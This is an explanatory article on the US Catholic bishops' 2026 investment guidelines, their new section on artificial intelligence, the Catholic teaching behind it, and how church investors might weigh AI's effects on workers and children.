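# The US Catholic bishops' 2026 investment guidelines and artificial intelligence

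## The bishops' conference and its investment guidelines

The Socially Responsible Investment Guidelines are the moral rules that the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), the national body of the country's Catholic bishops, follows when it invests its own money. The bishops first issued them in 1991 and revised them in 2003, 2021 and 2026. The latest revision, which they approved in Baltimore on 18 November 2026, adds a section on artificial intelligence and provisions on private prisons, immigrant detention, cryptocurrency and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Only the conference has to follow the guidelines, but dioceses, religious orders and other Catholic organisations may adopt them.

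### The conference and its money

The conference's earliest predecessor was a council that the bishops formed in 1917 to coordinate Catholic work during the First World War. The white paper *Conformity of Institutional Shareholder Services Catholic Faith Based Proxy Voting Guidelines* lists the conference's stated purposes as coordinating Catholic activities in the United States, organising religious, charitable and welfare work at home and abroad, aiding education, and caring for immigrants. Each bishop runs his own diocese and answers to the pope. The conference can bind him only in the few matters that church law or the Vatican assigns to it, which do not include how a diocese invests.

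A body with these tasks has a payroll, long-term obligations and uneven income. In its audited accounts for 2023 and 2024, the USCCB (2025) lists three main sources of revenue: assessments that dioceses pay, national collections taken up in parishes, and government grants. The accounts also cover its investments and what it owes in pensions.

In 2025 the conference used its investments as a reserve to cover a gap in its income. Early that year the federal government suspended payments for refugee resettlement, which the conference had long done under contract. The conference sued, and in February it laid off about a third of its Migration and Refugee Services staff. It also withdrew $15 million from its long-term investments. According to the Catholic Review, the newspaper of the Archdiocese of Baltimore, Archbishop James Checchio later told the bishops that the conference had put the $15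 million back "once we received that money".

Checchio also reported that the conference's net assets, what it owns minus what it owes, rose by $35.5 million in 2024. Neither figure measures the portfolio, but together they suggest it is worth tens of millions of dollars or more. That is a lot of money for a charity but very little relative to the stock market. If the conference had put the whole $15 million into one company worth $1 trillion, as the largest technology companies are, it would have owned 0.0015 percent of it. Any influence the guidelines have over companies that develop AI must therefore come mostly from other investors' money or from the bishops' moral standing.

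### Investing by moral standards

Socially responsible investing means choosing and using investments by moral or social standards as well as by expected return. Christian (2026), in *US bishops revamp their investment guidelines to address AI, private prisons, crypto*, dates the practice to the social justice movements of the 1970s and says it grew more widely over the next two decades. Citing a history by Blaine Townsend, of the investment firm Bailard, she reports that Catholic nuns and sisters were among its early advocates in North America. The bishops issued their first guidelines fairly late, in 1991, after Catholic women had helped start the practice.

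A share is a part of the ownership of a company and usually carries a vote. Investors with moral standards can refuse to own a company because of what it does (exclusion), or sell the shares they already hold for the same reason (divestment). They can also keep their shares and use their position as shareholders to try to change the company (engagement). Engagement may be a conversation with the managers or a shareholder proposal, which is a resolution that an investor submits for all shareholders to vote on at the annual meeting. Most investors never attend that meeting and vote by proxy instead, often on the advice of specialised firms. One such firm, Institutional Shareholder Services, offers voting guidelines written for Catholic clients.

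Exclusion conflicts with engagement because a shareholder who sells also gives up the vote. Both become harder when the investor does not pick the companies. Much money is now invested in index funds, which hold all the companies in a published list, usually in proportion to their market value. Anyone who buys a fund of large American companies invests in the leading AI developers and chip makers, whether they want to or not, and the fund's manager normally casts the votes.

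The bishops take their standards from Catholic social teaching, the church's body of teaching on economic, political and social life. Popes and church councils have set it out in a series of documents, conventionally starting with *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) on capital and labour. The documents repeatedly teach that every person has a dignity that does not depend on usefulness or wealth, that economic life should serve the common good (the conditions that let everyone in a society flourish), and that the claims of the poor come first when interests collide. These principles do not specify which shares to buy. In the 2026 guidelines, which Christian quotes, the bishops describe the teaching as giving investors "tools for proper discernment".

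The need for such tools is itself part of church teaching. In their 1986 pastoral letter, *Economic Justice for All*, the American bishops accepted that the trustees of church funds must earn an adequate return, but held that stewardship also includes wider moral concerns. Pope John Paul II went further in his encyclical *Centesimus annus* of May 1991, calling the decision to invest in one place or one industry over another "a moral and cultural choice". On this view, even an investor who ignores moral questions is making a moral choice.

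### The versions of 1991, 2003 and 2021

The first guidelines followed that November, and the conference's Committee on Budget and Finance updated them in 2003. According to *Conformity of Institutional Shareholder Services Catholic Faith Based Proxy Voting Guidelines*, the 2003 version included a policy of avoiding firms involved in abortion and called the conference to "faithful, competent and socially responsible stewardship" of its funds. Because stewardship had to be competent as well as socially responsible, an investment that met every moral test but lost the reserve would have failed the bishops' own standard.

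The 2003 version stood until 17 November 2021, when the conference replaced it after two years of work. According to Christian Brothers Investment Services (CBIS), which manages money for Catholic institutions, a working group of bishops chaired by the conference's treasurer began by surveying the country's bishops. The group also met outside experts and firms that sell research on companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records, and it directed the conference's staff in writing the text. Sadowski (2021), in *Bishops approve new socially responsible investment guidelines*, reported two main changes: wider limits on where the conference would invest, and a policy of engaging with companies over practices that affect human dignity.

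The 2021 guidelines have three strategies:

- Avoid doing harm: do not invest in companies whose activities the church holds to be gravely wrong.
- Actively work for change: use the rights of a shareholder to press a company to behave better.
- Promote the common good: look for investments that do some positive good, such as helping poor communities.

The conference also wanted to keep the guidelines from becoming outdated, as the previous version had. CBIS reported at the time that the conference would review their relevance every three years. The firm called this "a huge breakthrough", though the bishops had not yet decided when or how the review would happen. On that schedule, the first review was due around November 2024, and the next version came two years later. This does not necessarily mean that the plan lapsed, because a review can end with a decision to leave the text unchanged,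 and drafting takes time (two years, on the last occasion). It is unclear whether the conference held a review in 2024. Still, the gap between versions fell from eighteen years to five.

The bishops voted in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's public release. A review completed on schedule in late 2024 would have come after the AI boom began but before *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which was published in May 2026 and centred on artificial intelligence. By waiting until 2026, the bishops could build on the encyclical when they added AI to the guidelines.

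### The 2026 revision

Archbishop Shelton Fabre of Louisville presented the new version to the bishops on Tuesday, 17 November 2026, the second day of their autumn assembly. Fabre chairs the Committee on Domestic Justice and Human Development, which handles the conference's work on social policy within the United States, including poverty, labour and prisons. Hale (2026), in *U.S. Catholic Bishops Add a Day of Prayer for Racial Justice*, credits that committee with writing the text. If Hale is right, responsibility for drafting has moved from the conference's finance officials to this committee, since the finance committee produced the 2003 update and the treasurer led the 2021 working group. The change may be modest, because bishops responsible for social policy also had a part in 2021. Bishop David Malloy, then chairman of the Committee on International Justice and Peace, spoke about the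 guidelines when they passed.

Fabre explained the revision largely as a matter of catching up with church teaching. InfoVaticana's *Los obispos de EE. UU. actualizan sus directrices de inversión* (2026), a Spanish-language report written before the vote, names five documents that he said the new text takes in. They are a mixed group:

| Document | What it is |
|---|---|
| *Magnifica humanitas* | Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, on AI |
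| *Dignitas infinita* | A declaration on human dignity from the Vatican's doctrinal office, 2024 |
| *Mensuram bonam* | Guidance for Catholic investors from the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, 2022 |
| Ethical and Religious Directives | The US bishops' rules for Catholic hospitals and other health services |
| Doctrinal note on technological manipulation | A 2023 statement by the US bishops' doctrine committee |

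The last document concerns medical and surgical alteration of the human body, including treatments for gender dysphoria. It is not about software, though its title might suggest otherwise. Of the five, only the encyclical has AI as its main subject. Only *Mensuram bonam* was written for investors, and it appeared a year too late to be used in the 2021 version.

Fabre described the AI section as the main novelty, InfoVaticana reported. *US bishops' updated guidelines for investing consider AI, environment, social justice* (Fraga, 2026) says the section concerns the technology's impact on society. Catholic Culture's *US bishops approve guidelines on socially responsible investing, diocesan financial reporting* groups the new provisions into three categories: artificial intelligence, emerging financial risks, and private prisons and immigrant detention. The method has changed less than the list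 of subjects. The guidelines still include both avoiding harm and working for change, and Fabre described shareholder action as "an important strategy", adding that divestment is sometimes the right course. His examples of issues for shareholder pressure were abortion, euthanasia and assisted suicide, all older Catholic concerns.

### The vote

The bishops voted the next day. The table shows the result alongside the 2021 vote and another vote from the same day in 2026, on an annual day of prayer for racial justice. The 2021 result comes from the USCCB's press release, *U.S. Bishops Approve Updated Socially Responsible Investment Guidelines*, and Hale reports the vote on the day of prayer.

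| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Total | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2021 | 216 | 10 | 5 | 231 | 93.5% |
| Guidelines, 2026 | 217 | 0 | 1 | 218 | 99.5% |
| Day of prayer, 2026 | 180 | 15 | 7 | 202 | 89.1% |

The guidelines received one more vote in favour in 2026 than in 2021, while the number of bishops who voted no or abstained fell from fifteen to one. Thirteen fewer bishops took part in 2026, and the conference's membership had changed. Bishops must offer their resignation at 75 and lose their vote in the conference when they retire, so some of the ten who voted no in 2021 may have retired. Others may have been absent or changed their minds. It is not possible to tell from the vote totals how many did each.

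The third row shows that the assembly does not simply pass whatever its committees bring to it. Fifteen bishops voted against a day of prayer on the same Wednesday, but none voted against the investment guidelines. The unanimous vote therefore indicates that no bloc of bishops objected strongly enough to the text, including its parts on AI and immigrant detention, to oppose the whole.

The bishops cast one vote on the whole document, which also covers abortion, weapons and much else, so the 217 votes in favor do not show that 217 bishops hold a considered view about investing in AI. A bishop who cared only about the other subjects could have voted yes while thinking the AI section weak or premature. The conference usually lets bishops submit written amendments between the presentation of a text and the vote on it, and the final count does not show which objections the drafters met at that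 stage. Approving the guidelines also did not oblige a bishop to change how his own diocese invests. The same assembly approved the conference's 2027 budget and a resolution on diocesan financial reporting. The resolution does require the bishops in each church province to send information about their finance councils to the archbishop who heads it.

The rest of the meeting offers better evidence that the bishops were thinking about AI. They heard a report from the conference's task force on protecting human dignity in the age of AI. Hertzler-McCain (2026) reported in *Catholic bishops vote to divest from private prisons, pass guidelines on AI* that Bishop Oscar Cantú spoke of significant anxiety about the technology among Catholics and among his fellow bishops.

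## What the guidelines say about artificial intelligence, and why

### What the AI section covers

Public summaries of the new AI section give its subjects but not its individual rules. Fraga reports that the guidelines address AI's impact on society and "look at the economy, education and healthcare, among other issues". These may be the areas where the bishops want investors to consider AI's effects, or just other subjects in the guidelines. The first reading seems more likely, because the Vatican had already divided the topic in much the same way. Its January 2025 note *Antiqua et nova* has separate parts on AI and society, the economy and labour, health care, and education. The US bishops covered the same areas when they wrote to Congress about AI that June.

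If that reading is right, the section concerns many companies that most people would not call AI companies. The table lists benefits and harms that the Vatican (2025) described in three of these areas, along with the kinds of business that could cause them.

| Area | Possible good | Possible harm | Businesses involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and work | Higher productivity, fewer tedious tasks | Lost jobs and skills, constant monitoring, gains that go to a few | Most large employers, sellers of automation software |
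| Education | Help fitted to each pupil, wider access | Pupils who get answers without learning to reason, false or biased material | Publishers, school-software firms, chatbot makers |
| Health care | Better diagnosis, care for people far from a doctor | Machines in place of the bond between patient and carer, better medicine for the rich | Hospital chains, insurers, medical-device makers |

It is unclear whether the bishops want investors to exclude companies that cause such harms, engage with them, favour better competitors or only weigh the harm when deciding whether to invest. It is also unclear whether they rule out any AI company altogether.

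The evidence suggests that the guidelines do not broadly exclude AI developers. Hale reports that the conference will no longer invest in companies that "build or administer" private prisons, but in Hertzler-McCain's headline the bishops vote to "divest from private prisons" and only to "pass guidelines on AI investment". A ban on AI developers would also have been much bigger news than a ban on prison operators, because it would have forced the conference to sell its shares in some of the most valuable companies on the stock market. A narrow exclusion for one especially harmful product remains possible.

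A diocesan newspaper quoted the advice "Encourage them to be moral in what they do" in its headline for Christian's *U.S. bishops update investment guidelines to address AI, cryptocurrency, private prisons* (2026). The advice suits an investor who keeps the shares and talks to the company, but it may refer to the guidelines as a whole, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular.

The 2021 version had no AI section. The closest provisions covered media and telecommunications, which the USCCB presented as new areas at the time. An investor can look up which companies belong to those industries, but companies in every industry use AI, which made the 2026 guidelines harder to draft.

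Some of the general language in the guidelines also applies to AI. In the 2026 text, which Christian quotes, the bishops commit the conference to investing in companies that "promote human dignity and enhance the common good". By that standard, a company that uses AI to find tumours earlier could be a morally good investment. The bishops add that the conference does not endorse any investment firm's products, so no fund manager can cite the guidelines as the bishops' approval of a "Catholic" AI fund.

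### The teaching of *Magnifica humanitas*

The main source for the bishops' thinking about AI is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical that Fabre said the revision incorporates. Leo XIV (2026) gave its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He dated it 15 May, the anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, although the Vatican released it ten days later. According to *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*, an article from Australian Catholic University, Leo intended a parallel between his predecessor's response to the industrial revolution and his own response to an AI revolution.

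Leo XIII defended private property and did not condemn factories, but he held that employers owed their workers a living wage and humane conditions, even when a desperate worker had agreed to less. Applied to AI, this approach allows Catholics to invest in the technology and holds its owners responsible for how they use it.

Leo XIV also warns against "equating this type of 'intelligence' with that of human beings", as quoted by FaithInvest, an organisation that advises religious groups on investing. He says AI systems imitate some functions of human intelligence but "do not undergo experiences, do not possess a body". Some philosophers would dispute this, or would say that nobody knows whether an artificial system could have experiences. Much of the practical teaching applies either way. If a hospital sends a sick man home because of a software error, he is harmed whether or not the software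 has experiences.

Leo writes that AI is already part of "the fabric of daily life", but that nobody can predict its long-term effect on people or the common good. An investor could use this uncertainty to justify either waiting for better evidence or acting before the harm is hard to undo. Leo leans towards acting early, which he calls a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human".

ACU also reports complaints about the growing concentration of technological power and about systems that reduce people to data or economic functions. A company can fix the second problem by changing how it treats people. Concentration is much harder for a shareholder to change, because a dominant market position is often what makes the shares worth owning. An investor who asks a leading AI company to be less dominant is asking it to be less profitable, and other shareholders have little reason to agree.

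In paragraph 176 of the encyclical, Hale notes, Leo asked pardon for the church's part in legitimising slavery. Christians, including popes, once accepted an economic practice that denied the dignity of the people it used. This history gives Catholic investors a reason not to assume that a business is acceptable because it is legal and respectable people own shares in it.

Catholic fund managers have already drawn their own conclusions from the encyclical. CBIS's *AI and the Catholic Investor's Responsibility* interprets Leo's call to "disarm" AI as reducing the technology's destructive tendencies, and his call to "build" as using investors' influence for humane ends. CBIS insists that disarming AI does not mean abandoning innovation. This reading is reasonable, but it also suits a firm whose clients want stock market returns. A stricter reader might think that some AI products should not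 exist and that shareholder influence cannot improve them.

### The Vatican note, the letter to Congress and the ten steps

The Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education jointly wrote *Antiqua et nova*, which came out under Pope Francis sixteen months before the encyclical. It first distinguishes human intelligence from what AI does, then explains the Christian understanding of human intelligence, and finally gives guidance on particular uses. This order is deliberate, because if human intelligence were only the ability to complete tasks, a machine that completed them better would have a better version of it, and it would be hard to explain why a person should ever have priority over the machine.

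The note bears directly on investing because it makes respect for human dignity the standard by which owners of AI, along with its developers, operators, regulators and users, should judge the technology. The owner of an AI system is normally a company, and the note leaves open whether the company's responsibility passes to someone who holds 0.001 percent of its shares.

On 9 June 2025 the US bishops sent congressional leaders a letter entitled *Artificial Intelligence: Principles and Priorities*. The USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* lists the letter's subjects as family life, labour and the economy, health care, education, political and civic life, warfare, energy and the environment. The bishops' leading principle was that human dignity "must always be at the center of technological development". They called the letter "a modest initial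 reflection" for legislators who were considering federal policy, according to Catholic News Agency.

The conference became more concise as it grew more worried. On 3 September 2026 it published a single page called *10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity*, as Catholic Culture's *USCCB publishes brief text on AI* reports. In it the USCCB calls on people to:

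- protect children and the vulnerable
- promote the dignity of work
- ensure that human beings are responsible for decisions
- be responsible stewards of creation
- defend truth in the digital age
- protect privacy, personal data and personal freedom
- ensure transparency and accountability
- direct innovation toward the common good
- build international cooperation rooted in solidarity

These are goals for society as a whole. Some are easy to turn into questions for a company, such as who can overrule the software and what data it keeps about children. International cooperation is mostly a matter for governments, and an investor can do little about it except object when a company lobbies against it. The goals can also conflict. A chatbot maker that wants to keep children away from adult material has to find out which users are children, and the more reliable methods involve collecting identity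 documents or images of faces. These methods protect children but reduce everyone's privacy, and an investor can't tell from a one-page list how much loss of privacy to accept.

### Dignity, work, responsibility and creation

In the church's usage, human dignity is the worth each person has by being created in the image of God. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* stresses that this worth does not depend on skills, intellectual achievement or success. This matters more as AI gets better. If people's worth rested on what they can do, it would fall every time a machine overtook them at something. In the church's view, a worker whose skills have lost their market value has lost income and perhaps a vocation, but still has the same claim to be treated well.

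The idea also limits the trade-offs an investor can accept. Suppose a product makes a million customers slightly happier but drives a few teenagers to despair. Its total benefits might outweigh its harms, but an investor who starts from the dignity of each person still has to ask whether the company is using the few for the sake of the many.

The dignity of work goes beyond pay. John Paul II wrote in his 1981 encyclical *Laborem exercens* that work is for the person, not the person for work. Through work, people support their families, develop their abilities and contribute to a community. A generous payment to someone who loses a job to AI replaces the lost wages but may do nothing to replace the other benefits. In *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican therefore prefers AI that complements workers to AI that replaces them. It also objects to systems that keep people employed but reduce them to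 following a machine's pace.

In this teaching, the church asks those who gain from a change to take account of the people who lose by it. The teaching does not give anyone a right to keep a particular job forever. For example, the church did not ask nineteenth-century railways to keep employing coachmen.

Human responsibility for decisions means that some person can answer for what an AI system does. According to *Antiqua et nova*, only a human being is a moral agent, so responsibility cannot pass to the machine. A company can easily meet this requirement on paper without anyone really making the decisions. For example, an insurer could have one employee approve a thousand automated refusals a day, with a few seconds for each. An investor who takes the principle seriously has to ask whether the reviewer has enough time and knowledge to judge each case, and the power to disagree with the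 system.

Care for creation is the duty to look after the natural world, for its own sake and for the people who depend on it. The Vatican applies this duty to the large amounts of electricity and water that AI consumes and to the carbon emissions that result. It objects to the word "cloud" because the word makes data processing sound immaterial. The duty applies to data-centre operators, power companies and chip makers even when the software is harmless. The duty can also count in favour of AI, for example when a utility uses AI to waste less power.

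### The task force on AI

Two months before the conference approved the guidelines, its Administrative Committee, which acts as its board of directors, created the Task Force on Preserving Human Dignity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. It did so after meeting representatives of technology companies and AI specialists on 16 September 2026. In the USCCB's *U.S. Bishops' Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), spokesperson Chieko Noguchi said the participants had discussed AI's "real and present dangers", how companies could prevent misuse and guarantee human oversight, and how the church could contribute to "the moral foundation of AI models". More than a dozen bishops also went to Capitol Hill to urge Congress to pass safety measures and protect children online.

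The task force promotes policies that protect human dignity, religious liberty, democratic institutions, workers, families and vulnerable people. Its chairman is Bishop Oscar Cantú of San José, whose diocese includes much of Silicon Valley. As Christian reported in *Humans must remain in control of AI, says bishop* (2026), it has eight bishops as members, among them Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, and three lay consultants:

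- Charles Camosy, a theologian and ethicist at the Catholic University of America
- Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame
- Kim Daniels, who directs Georgetown University's Initiative on Catholic Social Thought and Public Life

None of the three is an investor or an engineer. That suits a group concerned mainly with moral teaching and public policy, but it would be a weakness if the conference asked the group to say which companies meet the guidelines.

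Cantú addressed the assembly on 18 November, the day of the vote. According to Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church's efforts to address AI* (2026), he told the bishops that AI had been "only occasionally in the headlines" a year earlier and was now there every day. "It is dizzying," he said, and asked how they could separate fact from hyperbole. He answered that the church should show "neither naïve enthusiasm nor unfounded fear" and should join technology leaders, public officials and communities in the conversation. He too drew the comparison with the industrial revolution and *Rerum novarum*.

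He spoke more urgently about control, telling Christian that humans must remain in charge of AI and that time to secure that oversight was running out. The task force plans to teach bishops about AI, work with Catholic universities on AI education and argue for legal safeguards. Crux's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions the legal safeguards in its headline.

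The task force probably had little influence on the wording of the AI section. Fabre's committee wrote the guidelines, and the conference named the task force's members only in October, a month before the vote. Still, the two efforts support each other. A law requiring companies to disclose how they use AI would give investors information they now lack, and shareholders could ask for some of it before any law passed.

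Cantú's speech also came hours before the expected stock-market debut of Anthropic, a leading AI developer. One of Anthropic's founders had stood beside Leo at the presentation of the encyclical in May. Before a developer lists its shares, an ordinary church fund can usually invest in it only indirectly, such as through a larger company that owns a stake. A listing makes the bishops' guidance more practical, because a diocesan treasurer can then buy the shares, refuse them or receive them automatically through an index fund. The founder's presence beside the pope shows that the Vatican is willing to talk to the company, but it does not settle whether a church fund should own the shares, since the bishops talk to many companies whose shares they might decline to own.

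Bishops have remained interested in AI since the assembly. At the start of December, four published reflections on it that drew extensively on the encyclical, as Christian reported in *'A tool in human hands'* (2026).

### The argument for weighing AI's effects

Put step by step, the case for including AI in investment guidelines runs as follows:

1. Technology should serve the human person.
2. Some uses of AI do not.
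3. Investors profit from those uses and can influence them.
4. So investors should weigh AI's effects when they choose investments and use their votes.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that people who profit from a practice and have some power over it should consider whether it is right. Catholics can base this on John Paul II's claim that every investment is a moral choice, and many nonreligious people would accept it too. The conclusion is modest, because the conference can weigh an effect and still give more weight to other considerations, including the return it needs.

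The principle that "technology should serve the human person" can rule out a product even when the company believes it serves people and customers pay for it. The bishops' standard also covers people who are not customers, such as workers, children and the neighbours of a data centre. Nor do the bishops treat a purchase as proof of benefit, because people buy things that harm them, especially products designed to be hard to stop using. But the principle cannot settle close cases. Two bishops could accept every word of *Magnifica humanitas* and disagree about whether a school should give its pupils AI tutors.

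The claim that some uses of AI fail the test is harder to deny, because one clear case is enough to establish it, and software that makes sexual images of real children is one. An objector can reply that the criminal who uses the tool is at fault, as when someone commits fraud by telephone. That reply is persuasive when the company could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented the misuse, but much less so when the company knew about it and kept the feature because it was popular.

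This objection is strongest on employment. Economies have absorbed many labour-saving machines, and cheaper services benefit customers, including poor ones. If AI creates as many good jobs as it ends, an investor who avoids every company that automates will have punished progress. The task force's call for worker protections is evidence of the bishops' concern, but not of how many people AI has put out of work. An investor can still judge how a particular company treated the people it dismissed without knowing how AI will affect employment as a whole, and can object to that treatment without opposing automation.

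The most serious difficulty is with the claim that investors profit from harmful uses of AI, because nearly every large company now uses AI somewhere. Supermarkets use it to forecast demand, banks to look for fraud, and drug makers to search for new compounds. If all of them are "AI companies", the term covers most of the stock market, and guidelines about AI companies don't help an investor choose between them.

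Investors should judge how a company uses AI. A bank that uses AI to spot stolen cards may run similar software to one that uses it to reject mortgage applicants without explanation or appeal, but only the second use raises a question under the ten steps. Investors should also consider the company's role. A developer sets limits on what its model will do. A chip maker has less control over any particular use, since it sells the same processors to hospitals and spammers. A company that buys the finished product decides whom it affects and whether a person can overrule it.

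This makes the task manageable, but the research it requires is expensive. Many exclusion rules depend on revenue. For example, an investor might refuse any company that earns more than 5 percent of its sales from tobacco. But a bank has no separate line of revenue for the software that ranks its borrowers, so a research firm cannot identify objectionable uses of AI from a company's accounts. It has to learn how each company uses AI, and companies publish little about that. For this reason alone, the bishops would have had difficulty writing a general AI exclusion that anyone could apply, whatever they thought about its morality. Asking companies questions works better because it also helps investors get the missing facts.

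Another doubt is whether investors can influence these companies at all. The conference's holdings are tiny relative to the market, and the founders of Meta and Alphabet control a majority of the votes at their companies. But there is some evidence that investors can have an effect. CBIS (2026) says it began pressing companies on children's online safety in 2017, filed shareholder proposals at Verizon and AT&T, and later joined others at Meta and Alphabet. It says this work helped produce better detection tools, wider safety features and limits on how strangers can contact minors on some platforms. These changes are real, but CBIS is describing its own success, and the companies also faced lawsuits, legislators and angry parents over the same years, so the investors' share of the credit is unknown. Even if investors had no influence, they may still have reason not to profit from a wrong they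 cannot stop.

A critic may also find the conclusion too weak, because an investor can "weigh" AI's effects briefly and then buy exactly what the index contains. Zellner and Devitt, writing for FaithInvest, recognise this problem when they say that the harder task is "to turn conviction into governance". They want the written investment policy, trustees' questions and the reports trustees receive to cover AI. Written policies can become a formality too. If trustees cannot say in advance what discovery about a company would make them vote against its directors or sell its shares, they are not weighing AI's effects.

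### Two examples: a call centre and a companion chatbot

A telephone company that replaced 800 of its 1,000 call-centre workers with AI would save $32 million a year, before paying for the software, if each worker cost $40,000 a year. On those facts alone, the company would not breach the bishops' standards. Call-centre work can be tedious and closely monitored, and customers may get quicker answers from AI.

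To apply the principle of the dignity of work, the investor looks at how the company makes the change. The company could dismiss all 800 people in a month, or it could let numbers fall as people leave, move some to other jobs and retrain the rest. A quarter of the first year's saving would provide $8 million for the second plan, or $10,000 for each person replaced. Shareholders would still receive most of the gain in the first year and all of it afterwards, so an investor who meets the managers can propose this plan knowing that the company can afford it.

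Many companies hire these workers through contractors, often in poorer countries such as India or the Philippines. When an AI system takes over the calls, the company ends the contract, and the jobs disappear without changing its own headcount. Because Catholic teaching gives priority to the poor, an investor who looks only at direct employees could miss the people with the strongest claim to consideration.

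Customers matter too, and under the principle of human responsibility, someone whose phone has been wrongly cut off should be able to reach a person with the authority to restore it. An investor might therefore support the automation but object to a system that keeps callers from reaching a person. Refusing to own the company would be a clumsy response, because competitors are probably doing the same and the investor would lose the chance to argue for better terms. Engaging with the company suits the case better, and the investor can count its treatment of workers for or against it when comparing it with others.

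Companion chatbots are AI programs designed to act as a friend or romantic partner, and some of their users are children. The bishops' teaching weighs much more heavily against these products. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* warns that children who grow used to chatbots may come to treat human relationships as transactions. It also says that presenting AI as a person should always be avoided. A companion chatbot that tells a lonely twelve-year-old it misses her does so by design, and the statement is false if Leo is right that these systems have no experiences. It is especially troubling if the company earns more the longer she stays.

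Defenders can point out that some isolated young people find comfort in such programs, and that a chatbot may be all they have to talk to at two in the morning. An investor should take this argument seriously and ask for evidence. The argument supports a carefully limited product that keeps adults informed, has built-in breaks and offers a quick route to human help in a crisis, but it gives little support to one designed to maximise the time children spend on it.

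Exclusion is more practical here than for AI in general. A rule against companies that offer companion chatbots to minors would target a specific activity, much as the rule on private prisons does, and an investor could check a company's products and age limits. The rule would still be hard to apply in some cases. Teenagers also confide in general-purpose chatbots not marketed as companions, and a specialist company may be privately owned while a very large company offers a similar feature among hundreds of others. Excluding the large company over one feature would mean giving up a large part of the market and any shareholder vote on how the feature works.

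Companies can change such products when they choose to. In November 2025 Character.AI, one of the best-known makers of companion chatbots, stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its characters. Parents had sued it and regulators were asking questions, so shareholders can't claim the change as their victory, but they can cite it as a precedent when another company says such a limit is impossible. CBIS is already working to keep children safe from AI, and its *Impact & Justice Quarterly Review* (2026) presents that work as a continuation of what Pope Francis asked of investors in technology companies a decade ago.

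## When a shareholder shares responsibility for what a company does

A church treasurer who buys shares in a companion-chatbot company did not design the chatbot or talk to children through it, so if the product is wrong, other people are committing the wrong. Catholic theologians discuss such cases as "cooperation with evil", which means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. "Evil" here means any morally wrong act, however small. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian bishop, shaped the doctrine, and later writers developed it in handbooks of moral theology.

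### Degrees of cooperation

Two people who rob a bank as equal partners are both robbers. It is harder to judge someone who plays a smaller part in another person's plan. *Appropriation of Evil* (Kaveny, 2000) lists some such cases that Catholic moralists have argued over: a locksmith whom robbers force at gunpoint to open a safe, a taxi driver who knowingly takes a customer to a brothel, and a clerk whose shop sells things he thinks are immoral.

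Theologians start with what the helper intends. In formal cooperation, the helper wants the wrong to happen, either for its own sake or as a means. *Morally Responsible Investing*, by Capizzi, Grabowski and colleagues, quotes Liguori, who says that such a person "concurs in the bad will of the other". Formal cooperation is never permissible. If a taxi driver taking a customer to a brothel hopes he will go in because the brothel pays a commission, the driver intends the wrong as a means to his own gain. If the driver wants only the fare, his cooperation is material, and whether he may drive depends on the circumstances.

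One circumstance is how close the help is to the wrong. Material cooperation is immediate when the helper's act coincides with the wrong. Kaveny's example is Patty Hearst, an heiress who took part in a 1974 bank robbery with the group that had kidnapped her. Even if she did not share the group's aims, an onlooker could not have told her apart from a willing robber. Most handbook authors were very reluctant to allow such an act except under duress.

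Mediate cooperation leaves some distance between the helper's act and the wrongdoer's. It is proximate when the distance is short and remote when it is long, and Kaveny measures that distance in time, place and causation. Someone who drives the robbers to the bank is closer to the robbery than a mechanic who serviced their car a month before. Help is also harder to justify if the robbers could not have managed without it than if they could have got it from anyone.

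Theologians define immediate cooperation differently. Kaveny defines it by the overlap between the cooperator's act and the wrongdoer's. Capizzi and colleagues call cooperation immediate, and therefore wrong, when the principal wrongdoer could not have acted without it. The difference could decide the case of an early investor in a bad start-up that would fail without the investor's money. Under Kaveny's definition, the investment is mediate but necessary, so it is hard to justify but not automatically forbidden, whereas under Capizzi and colleagues' definition it is immediate and therefore forbidden.

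Mediate cooperation needs a proportionate reason. The good the helper gains and the harm he avoids must outweigh the gravity of the other person's wrong and the closeness of the help. A clerk who would lose his job by refusing to sell something has a fairly strong reason to sell it. An investor can usually sell one share and buy another the same afternoon, so his reason for keeping a particular share is often weaker.

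The cost of leaving a company out of a fund depends on the company's size. Suppose a church fund of $10 million follows an index in which one company makes up 0.1 percent. In a year when that company returns 30 percent and all the others return 8 percent, leaving it out costs the fund about $2,200. If the company makes up 7 percent of the index, as the largest technology companies can, leaving it out costs $154,000. If the company returned less than the others, the fund would gain by leaving it out. An investor who thinks a company's wrongs are minor therefore has a better reason to keep it if it is a giant than if it is small.

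Finally, owning shares can give scandal, which in theology means doing something that makes others more likely to do wrong, for example by leading them to think the wrong is acceptable. The same shares can therefore be a bigger problem for a bishop than for a plumber. If Catholics learn that the bishops' conference owns shares in a companion-chatbot company, some may conclude that the product is fine for their children. The conference could reduce this risk by explaining publicly why it holds the shares and how it votes them.

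Kaveny notes that the categories are meant to bring out what a person should consider. These considerations may conflict, so the categories don't work like a formula.

### How the guidelines and *Mensuram Bonam* use the doctrine

According to Grabowski (2023) in *Investing in the Light of Faith*, the bishops refuse or sell shares under the conference's 2021 guidelines to avoid unacceptable cooperation and scandal. Grabowski is a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America who advises Knights of Columbus Asset Advisors, a Catholic investment manager.

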